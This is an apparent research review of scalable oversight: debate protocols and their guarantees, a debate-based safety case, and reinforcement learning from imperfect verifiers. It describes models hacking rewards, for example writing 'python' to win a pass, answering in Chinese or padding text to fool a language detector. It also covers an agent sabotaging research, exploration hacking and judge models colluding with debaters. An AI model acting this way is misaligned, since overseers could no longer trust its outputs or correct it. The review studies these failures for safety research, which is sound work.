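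The theorem is about equilibria, not training. At any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads, Alice is right with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided neither player could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 1%, this guarantees 95% accuracy, but only if neither player could gain more than about 0.0000024. The guarantee also requires that arguments be unstable on no more than about two questions in a million, and beyond Alice's knowledge on no more than about two in a million. The proof constructs Bob's estimates by online gradient descent, which is a learning method, but every step uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find one.

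Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. This only works if Bob's strategy is close to the best possible reply, since Alice can also earn a high payoff by lying to a weak Bob. Developers would also have to measure the average to within 0.0000024, which takes more than a billion debates if payoffs typically vary by 0.1 from one debate to the next.

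The bound treats the judge's answers as the truth, so it has no term for judging errors. In the same example, honesty guarantees Alice a payoff of 1/4,096, while the payoff in the last round, where the judge decides, can be as high as 1. If Alice could foresee a mistaken verdict that Bob couldn't, and get the full payoff in more than one debate in 4,096, lying could give her a higher average payoff than honesty guarantees.

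### Barnes's objections

Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Barnes praised the proofs but was not persuaded that they change much. Barnes thought the problem had always been to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated blocks dishonest arguments but also loses those honest ones. Barnes called the stability condition strong, because it excludes proofs in which every step must be right, and said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post.

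Irving agreed with this assessment. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should still find the result significant, because they had not realised that only the acceptance of honest arguments was at stake. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they haven't shown how often real questions have stable arguments. They prove that a stable version exists if enough independent evidence supports each basic claim, since a majority vote can then be right despite some errors. But somebody has to judge whether the evidence is independent, because ten studies that reuse one faulty data set can all be wrong for the same reason.

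For mathematics, where a single wrong step can ruin a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and keeping debate for empirical questions. The theory also assumes that the two debaters are similar models. Irving pointed this out when a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, and added that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't counter.

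### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol in which Alice states an answer to every subclaim and Bob picks one at random to examine. Bob doesn't have to estimate anything.

Suppose 99 papers bear on a claim, and Alice says that 66 support it. If most of the papers are actually against it, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 answers are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of picking a false one. If Alice says instead that 50 papers support the claim, a single false answer could change the conclusion, and Bob's chance of picking it falls to 2%. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

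For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight t_i. He chooses the weights with the smallest sum such that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and for correct answers it equals the ρ of the stability condition. If it exceeds the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form one of those sets, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least ρ^(−d).

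With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is one debate in 1,024, whereas the full tree, with 99 subclaims per split, has about 9.5 billion final claims. Li and colleagues prove that no method that treats the judge as a black box can do much better. For some false answer, Bob and the judge together need a number of queries proportional to ρ^d.

The guarantee holds for each question separately, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so an honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, and Bob's sampling works whatever Alice does. Since the sampling rule is explicit, developers could program Bob instead of training a network. Alice would then train against a fixed opponent, which would prevent the two from cycling. But the theorem doesn't show that training makes Alice honest. In this example, Alice may lose only one debate in 1,024 by lying, which is a weak signal to learn from.

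Random judging errors weaken the signal further. With a perfect judge, about 3,070 debates are enough to catch a liar with 95% probability. If the judge gets 1% of final claims wrong at random, an honest Alice loses 1% of debates and a liar may lose only 1.1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence then takes about 120,000 debates.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

More debates don't help if the judge's mistakes are systematic. In the example with 99 papers, suppose the judge wrongly approves ten of the 17 papers that Alice lies about. Bob's chance of exposing a lie then drops from 26% to 11%. If the judge wrongly approves all 17, his chance drops to zero, however often they debate.

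Asking more people helps only if most of them are right. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right about a question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a misleading phrase lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Charlie Steiner raised this problem in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. His example was people who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose their tone. If Bob predicts the truth, the judge marks his estimates wrong. If he predicts the biased verdicts, his estimates contradict one another, and Alice can win by pointing that out.

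Irving replied that safety depends on whether a full examination of every branch would give safe results, even with small errors in it, and separately on whether debate training produces one of those results. Systematic bias can break the first condition, and then even a perfect debate only reproduces the biased result faster. Irving called this a big issue and hoped for protocols that resist at least some kinds of systematic error.

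### Proofs with a single prover

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They show that one untrusted prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning it doesn't change when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose an AI system reviews a contract by answering 10,000 questions as a human expert would, and the result changes only if more than 5% of the answers are wrong. The system lists all its questions and answers. If its result is false even though it follows from the list, more than 500 answers must be wrong, and checking 59 at random with the expert finds a wrong answer with 95% probability. The full protocol also requires the system to prove that it asked the right questions and drew the right conclusion. If later questions depend on earlier answers,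 the system must first send checksums of the list, so that it can't change entries after the verifier reveals which ones it will inspect.

Robustness also gives some protection against a biased expert. If the expert is wrong on no more than 5% of the questions, the result is the same as with a perfect expert, even if the errors are systematic. But an expert who wrongly rejects 1% of right answers at random would reject at least one of 59 in about 45% of honest reviews, so the verifier would have to tolerate a few failures and make more checks.

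Chen and colleagues' other method needs only one oracle query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be written in this form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that algebraic methods could work for human judgement, because using them would in effect require reading the code behind that judgement.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can cover every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. Debate has only a limited advantage over a single prover here. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a single prover can give the same guarantees as a debate if the honest opponent needs little computation. An opponent adds most when it can do work that takes more computation than the verifier has.

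### A safety case that assumes convergence

All these theorems leave a gap between the equilibrium and the trained system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this gap an explicit part of its argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper.

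| Premise | Evidence it would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that efficient models can play it, signs that training has levelled off, and evidence that the models aren't avoiding better strategies | Nobody has a reliable way to get the last kind of evidence |
| Errors are rare at that equilibrium | A proof that debate matches a full examination of every argument, and tests of the judges | Stability on real questions, and systematic judging errors |
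| Online training stops the error rate from drifting | Records showing that updates are frequent and reach every copy of the model | The premise fails where a few errors can do great harm |
| The remaining error rate is tolerable | An analysis of the worst that the remaining errors could do together | The errors may be coordinated |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case along these lines yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying systems after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

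The first premise has the least support. A levelled-off reward is weak evidence of an equilibrium, since average payoffs can stay flat while strategies cycle. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that the model doesn't want people to know about. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't missing a much better reply. But the same would happen if Bob kept holding back a better reply, or if the training method couldn't find it.

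For the second premise, Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. Developers could check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, but judges who are accurate in mathematics may be less accurate on questions of research strategy. The plan also uses a model to simulate the human judges, so developers would need evidence that this model is accurate and doesn't collude with the debaters.

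The third premise relies on the same debates and judges as the first two. Frequent retraining can correct a model that drifts away from what the judge rewards, but it also reinforces any false answer the judge consistently approves.

For the fourth, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can. They limit the damage by resetting the data centre regularly and accepting a paper only if it passes several debates. If a sabotaged paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each of three debates, it would pass all three one time in a thousand, but if the judges shared the same blind spot, it could still pass all three one time in ten.

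## Theory: optimising against a fixed verifier that errs

The verifier in RLVR usually stays the same throughout training. Any mistakes it makes might only slow the policy's learning, or they might change what the policy learns. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out which happens for one kind of mistake.

### How J sets the direction

Rad and colleagues analyse Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual training method for RLVR, on a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the policy answers wrongly. The verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, with J = a − b. The average mark is q = a − Jp, and the standard deviation of the marks is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a right answer scores J/σ(p) more than a wrong one on average.

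Training changes p by adjusting a number z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Raising z slightly changes the log-probability of a wrong answer at rate 1 − p and that of a right answer at rate −p. Weighting these rates by the scores, and by how often each kind of answer occurs, gives an average push on z of −p(1 − p)J/σ(p). Turning a change in z into a change in p brings in another factor of p(1 − p). With learning rate η, the result is

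$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. Wrong answers die out if J is above 0 and take over if J is below 0. If J is 0, p has no trend and drifts only through random sampling. A policy that never gives a right answer stays that way, because it has no right answers to reinforce.

### Rate, not fate

According to this equation, training with a verifier at J = 0.5 reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and estimate that it takes roughly twice as many steps.

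That estimate is reasonable early in training but too low later. Suppose the verifier accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, and the policy starts at 50% accuracy. Under the equation, reaching 90% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, 99% about five times as long, and 99.9% 14 times as long. The gap widens because the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² if the verifier accepts every right answer, but only as 1/t if it rejects some of them.

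The mix of errors also affects how fast the policy learns. With J = 0.3 and 10% of answers right, the policy learns 2.6 times faster from a verifier that makes only false rejections than from one that makes only false acceptances. When nearly all answers are right, it learns faster from the one that makes only false acceptances.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the one it started from. If the reference policy is wrong with probability p_ref, the penalty adds the term

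$$\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}\,(1-p)}{p\,(1-p_{\text{ref}})}$$

where β is its strength. Training now settles where the two forces balance, and that point depends on J. For a policy that starts with 30% right answers and a β one twentieth of η, a perfect verifier leads to 96% accuracy and the 75%/25% verifier to 86%. Longer training won't close this gap, as Gupta and Joshi also point out. If J is negative, the penalty prevents a complete collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than it started.

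All of this assumes that the verifier errs at random, so every wrong answer has the same chance b of passing. In a version of the model with many possible answers, Rad and colleagues find that the wrong answers become more equally likely as they disappear, so no single wrong answer dominates.

### One wrong answer that always passes

A made-up example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what happens when wrong answers differ. A policy starts with 30% right answers, 69% ordinary wrong answers and 1% exploits. The verifier accepts these at rates of 0.90, 0.05 and 1.00. The example uses plain replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which each type's share x_i grows at a rate equal to its acceptance rate f_i minus the current average:

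$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f), \qquad x_i(t)\propto x_i(0)\,e^{f_i t}$$

Rad and colleagues show that training follows such dynamics if each step is small and carries a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy.

| Time | Right | Ordinary wrong | Exploits | Share the verifier accepts | J on current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 31% | 0.84 |
| 6.7 | 93% | 0.7% | 6% | 90% | 0.00 |
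| 10 | 92% | 0.04% | 8% | 91% | −0.10 |
| 34 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 80 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 99.9% | −0.10 |

Right answers have a large advantage over ordinary wrong ones, so they take over quickly. Exploits have an advantage of only 0.1 over right answers, so they take much longer to displace them, but nothing prevents them from doing so. The verifier's acceptance rate rises the whole time, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

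J falls even though the verifier stays the same, because ordinary wrong answers disappear and exploits become nearly all of the remaining errors. In these dynamics, accuracy x changes at the rate x(1 − x)J, with J measured on the current answers, so accuracy peaks when J reaches zero. Measured on a stored sample of the policy's first answers, J would still be 0.84 at time 80. Rad and colleagues advise developers to measure J early, which is useful for ruling out a hopeless verifier, but developers also have to keep measuring it on the policy's current answers.

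The collapse also depends on false rejections. If the verifier accepted every right answer, right answers and exploits would grow at the same rate and keep their starting ratio of 30 to 1. Accuracy would settle near 97%, and J would fall to zero. If the verifier rejected just 1% of right answers, exploits would still take over and make up half of all answers by about time 340. False rejections only slow learning in Rad and colleagues' equation, but here they let exploits grow faster than right answers.

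The timing depends on the dynamics. In ordinary gradient training, the update to each answer is proportional to how often the policy gives it, so a 1% exploit would become rarer at first and take over much later. A policy that samples only a few responses per prompt might stop producing the exploit before then. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) reports both plateaus and collapses in real training runs.

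### Which scores can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, explain more generally why random errors are much safer. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the score that training uses. The proxy is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It sometimes gives equal scores to outcomes whose true rewards differ, but it never scores a worse outcome above a better one.

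The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, earns 0.5 from both rewards. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but 1 from the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all random policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. They also prove that other unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this second theorem, which requires that the policies differ in more than one direction.

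A language model is a random policy, so the strict result applies. If a verifier's errors are random, with the same rates on every prompt, a policy's expected score is b + J × accuracy. When J is positive, a policy can't raise its expected score without raising its accuracy. Once some wrong answers pass more often than others, the score no longer depends on accuracy alone. In the three-type example, a policy that gives only exploits scores 1.00 and one that gives only right answers scores 0.90. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, the exploit policy would beat one that was right 99% of the time and gave ordinary wrong answers otherwise.

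Nearly every real verifier is hackable by this definition, so it is a poor guide to which verifiers will cause trouble. The definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exist, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) looks for a definition that also specifies which proxies are reasonable and how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking.

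Everitt and colleagues' 2017 theory of corrupted rewards addresses a similar problem, including agents that tamper with the reward signal itself. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that a few corrupted states can make an agent do almost as badly as possible. An exploit that grows from 1% of answers to 99% is an example.

### Theories of exploitable errors

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory the largest open problem in this area. They found no counterpart to Rad and colleagues' analysis that covers errors a policy can exploit under GRPO. Two recent papers provide part of the missing theory.

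*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a condition for exploits to gain on right answers when the verifier accepts both. Let A be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h}=A(1-A)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that make right answers, exploits and rejected answers more likely. The first term is positive if learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones helps exploits more than it helps right answers. For example, learning to write programs that run might help a coding model write programs that simply print the expected outputs more than it helps the model write correct ones. This term can also be negative, which holds exploits back. The other term is never negative and grows with h, so exploits that are already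 common tend to reinforce themselves.

The same paper proves that developers can't detect exploits from the training record alone, however complete it is. If the wrong answers accepted in any run had instead been right, the verifier would have given the same marks, so the training and its record would have been the same. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore flag exploits equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the record is guaranteed to reduce exploits without also reducing right answers.

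Developers therefore need audits, in which someone checks a sample of accepted answers by other means. At the accuracy peak in the three-type example, a random sample of 50 accepted answers would have a 97% chance of including at least one exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* also describes how to feed audit results back into training. This correction makes exploits rarer and right answers more common if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward.

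*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result that matches the 97% case. The policy that maximises the verifier's score minus a KL penalty keeps the starting odds between any two answers that the verifier scores equally. Under gradient training, however, the more common of two equally accepted answers becomes more likely relative to the other, even on a single prompt. Training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to other prompts, because the same parameters produce them all.

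Suppose the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on 60% of prompts, and the model is equally likely to give that answer on every prompt. Training on prompts where the verifier accepts the answer makes it more likely on all prompts, and training on the others makes it less likely. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that the answer becomes more likely overall if the 60% acceptance rate exceeds the model's current pass rate. The answer can therefore become more common while the pass rate is 40% and less common once the pass rate reaches 80%.

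They tested the idea on a small network that learned 64 multiplication problems, keeping the false-acceptance rate the same throughout. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, with individual runs ranging from 2% to 56%. A wrong answer that was accepted on more problems persisted more at every learning rate at which training converged, but whether it became more or less common overall depended on the learning rate.

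Both theories assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer, so they leave out the false rejections that let the exploit win in the three-type example. Both also use plain gradients without GRPO's normalisation.

### Resampling until the verifier accepts

A verifier can also improve answers without any training. The model keeps answering until the verifier accepts, and the user gets the accepted answer. If a share x of the model's answers is right, the accepted answer is right with probability

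$$\frac{xa}{xa+(1-x)b}$$

With x = 0.1, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, this is 67%. A larger budget doesn't help, because each new attempt has the same chance of being a wrong answer that passes. On a harder question, where only 1% of answers are right, the same verifier gives 15%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested a formula for the long-run gain on 144 pairs of solver and verifier models. The formula's predictions matched the measured gains more closely with ten attempts than with three.

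Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on programming problems. They used ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were correct. For several weaker models, even the programs that passed the unit tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of resampling could let those models catch up.

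More attempts can even do harm when the questions vary in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few tries, so later attempts go to hard questions, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting answers is worthwhile only when more than 80% of them are right. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that stopping after five attempts or fewer was best for all four models they tested.

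If a verifier gives scores instead of verdicts, users can raise the threshold for accepting an answer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the accuracy of the accepted answers then depends on the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted (a) against the share of wrong answers accepted (b) at every threshold. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches a limit set by the curve's slope near zero, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. If 10% of the generated answers are right, a slope of 18 gives a limit of 67%, and a slope of 81 gives 90%. The limit is 100% only if some right answers score higher than every wrong one. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers leads to the same limit as N grows.

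Small trials can't reveal this limit, because accuracy with few attempts depends on the opposite end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can perform almost identically up to any chosen number of attempts and then diverge, with accuracy approaching 0% for one and 100% for the other.

The rates a and b also depend on the model that writes the answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that a stronger model's wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring the error rates whenever the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the answering model got stronger. If it still accepted 90% of right answers, it would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to only 62%. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding about weaker models, because a stronger model makes fewer errors even though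 they are harder to catch.

With these error rates, resampling stops at 67% accuracy, but training can reach 100% under Rad and colleagues' equation because it applies the filter repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, which is 18 here, so accuracy rises from 10% to 67%, then 97%, then 99.8%. This works only if the verifier makes fresh random errors each time. A test suite always gives the same program the same verdict, so repeating the filter removes no more wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for such a verifier, the best policy approaches the same mix of answers as resampling as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, which here means it would be right only 67% of the time.

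## Experiments with a fixed verifier: delay, plateau or collapse

The theory of fixed verifiers predicts that random errors slow a policy's learning, and that wrong answers the verifier always accepts can come to dominate the policy's output. To tell these outcomes apart, experimenters have to measure accuracy separately from the verifier's marks, so they need to know every right answer. Egashira and colleagues therefore started with a perfect checker and added errors to it.

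### Errors added to a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two base models to add and subtract three to six long decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited sums like this and check the answers exactly. They trained the models for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers per question, then tested them on 500 further questions.

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
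|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
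| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false rejections lowered Qwen's final accuracy by at most 3.4 points. Its accuracy rose more slowly but ended near the same level, which the paper calls a delay. The loss was larger for OLMo, which finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. The run doesn't show whether more training would have closed the gap.

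A policy can often learn to avoid systematic false rejections. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, so at first almost nothing passed. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but with a delay. A policy can't avoid the rejections if the checker rejects every answer to some class of questions, because it gets no signal about that class.

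Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. The checker that accepts near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All four answers to a question then usually got the same mark, so accuracy plateaued. Accuracy also plateaued under the "Certainly" rule, where Qwen mainly lost reliability. It got at least one of 16 attempts right on 90% of questions, compared with 91% after training with the perfect checker and 86% before any training.

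### Why one trigger is worse than another

"Certainly" and "python" both guaranteed a pass. The models opened with "Certainly" and then did the sum, mostly correctly. But to produce "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so training reinforced guessing and accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

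$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is the advantage of answer y, the normalised mark that GRPO would give it with a perfect checker. Suppose two of four answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 1/3, while a phrase that appears only in a wrong answer has one of −1.

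They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different short phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
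| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with good work led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because training on right answers made them more common anyway. For phrases associated with bad work, the outcome depended heavily on frequency. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had nearly the same conditional advantage, but "let me verify", the rarer phrase, disappeared as the model improved, while "reason step by", which comes from the prompt, led the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering. This fits the theoretical result that gradient training favours the more common of two answers that the verifier accepts equally.

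A verifier's error rate before training does not reliably predict the outcome of training. In one experiment, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either above or below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models, especially OLMo, did worse than when near misses on both sides were accepted, probably because a one-sided rule pushes every estimate in the same direction.

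How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the flaw. Right answers always passed, so a model had more to gain from doing the sum when the trigger was less reliable.

The outcome depends on the learner as much as on the verifier. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. But its accuracy fell under the rule for near misses, except when the margin was extremely small. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

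### Mixing in true checks

Developers who can't run a perfect check at every step might run one occasionally. In the plateau cases, Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect checker at one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into something close to a delay. With "python", using it at one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it at one step in two.

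Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The flawed checker still passed almost everything, so nearly all further learning came from the true checks. With one true check every ten steps, a 500-step run has only 50.

### Why trials of random noise seem to disagree

Rad and colleagues tested their "rate, not fate" prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 20.8% with unaltered results, and to 18.6% when the verifier's J was 0.7. It barely changed at J = 0 and fell to 0.16% at J = −0.1. The direction of learning matched the theory in every case, but training stopped after two passes through the problems, before any noisy run had reached the clean run's accuracy.

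At J = 0.3, a verifier that made only false rejections led to 16.0% accuracy, and one that made only false acceptances led to 14.6%. This fits the equation, under which a policy with few right answers learns faster when the verifier's errors are all false rejections than when they are all false acceptances.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report much greater tolerance of wrong marks. They picked questions at random and reversed the mark on every answer to those questions. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct marks. Training failed only when 50% were reversed, where J is zero.

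Noise did far more harm in some of the small-model experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). The researchers decided separately for each answer whether to flip its mark. The results below are for a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones, so J is 0.3 in every row.

| Model and test | Clean marks | Noisy marks | Noisy marks with correction |
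|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The losses range from 0.2 to 27 points at the same J, so J alone can't explain them. One reason is that these runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, and under those conditions noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. El Mansouri and colleagues propose correcting each mark by subtracting the false-acceptance rate and dividing by J. In the version of GRPO used for the table, the subtraction cancels out when training compares answers with their group's average, so the correction only strengthens the reward relative to the penalty, by a factor of about 3.3 at J = 0.3. This alone recovers several points, which suggests that the penalty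 caused part of the loss.

The runs also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, adding clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. That test had no run with clean marks, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from noise. Each experiment used a single random seed. With milder noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B run reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% from clean marks, so the clean run can't have been the best this model could do.

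More compute doesn't necessarily help. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with injected errors, and sampling more answers per question did not close the accuracy gap. The theory's claim, though, is mainly about longer training rather than larger groups of answers.

The errors also differ in whether they affect single answers or the whole group of answers to a question. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single marks can only slow learning. But Gupta and Joshi cite a coding experiment in which flipping 10% of single marks lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2.

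The choice of model and benchmark may matter most. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and its MATH-500 score still peaked at 70.2%. The score later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. Since a reward that ignores correctness can do nearly as well as a perfect verifier, a high score on this test is weak evidence that the policy learned from the verifier's verdicts.

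Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which random marks raised the MATH-500 score of the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct marks. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test in training, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems from their first part, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains. In the trials by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the marks were reversed on only 30% of questions, although J was 0.4.

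Noise can also damage abilities that the training never targeted. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) models false acceptances and false rejections as random errors with separate rates and derives two corrections. According to Gupta and Joshi, uncorrected noise in these experiments cut one Llama model's score on a science test from 73.9% to 43.9%. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training. Nobody has tested either correction against a false acceptance that the policy can exploit, and a correction based on average error rates cannot single out the answers that contain the trigger.

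### Judges and rule checkers with flaws of their own

Researchers had seen this kind of exploitation before RLVR became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against learned reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. They used a larger model's score as a stand-in for the true score, and it rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. RLVR appealed to researchers partly because answer keys and software tests seemed much harder to game.

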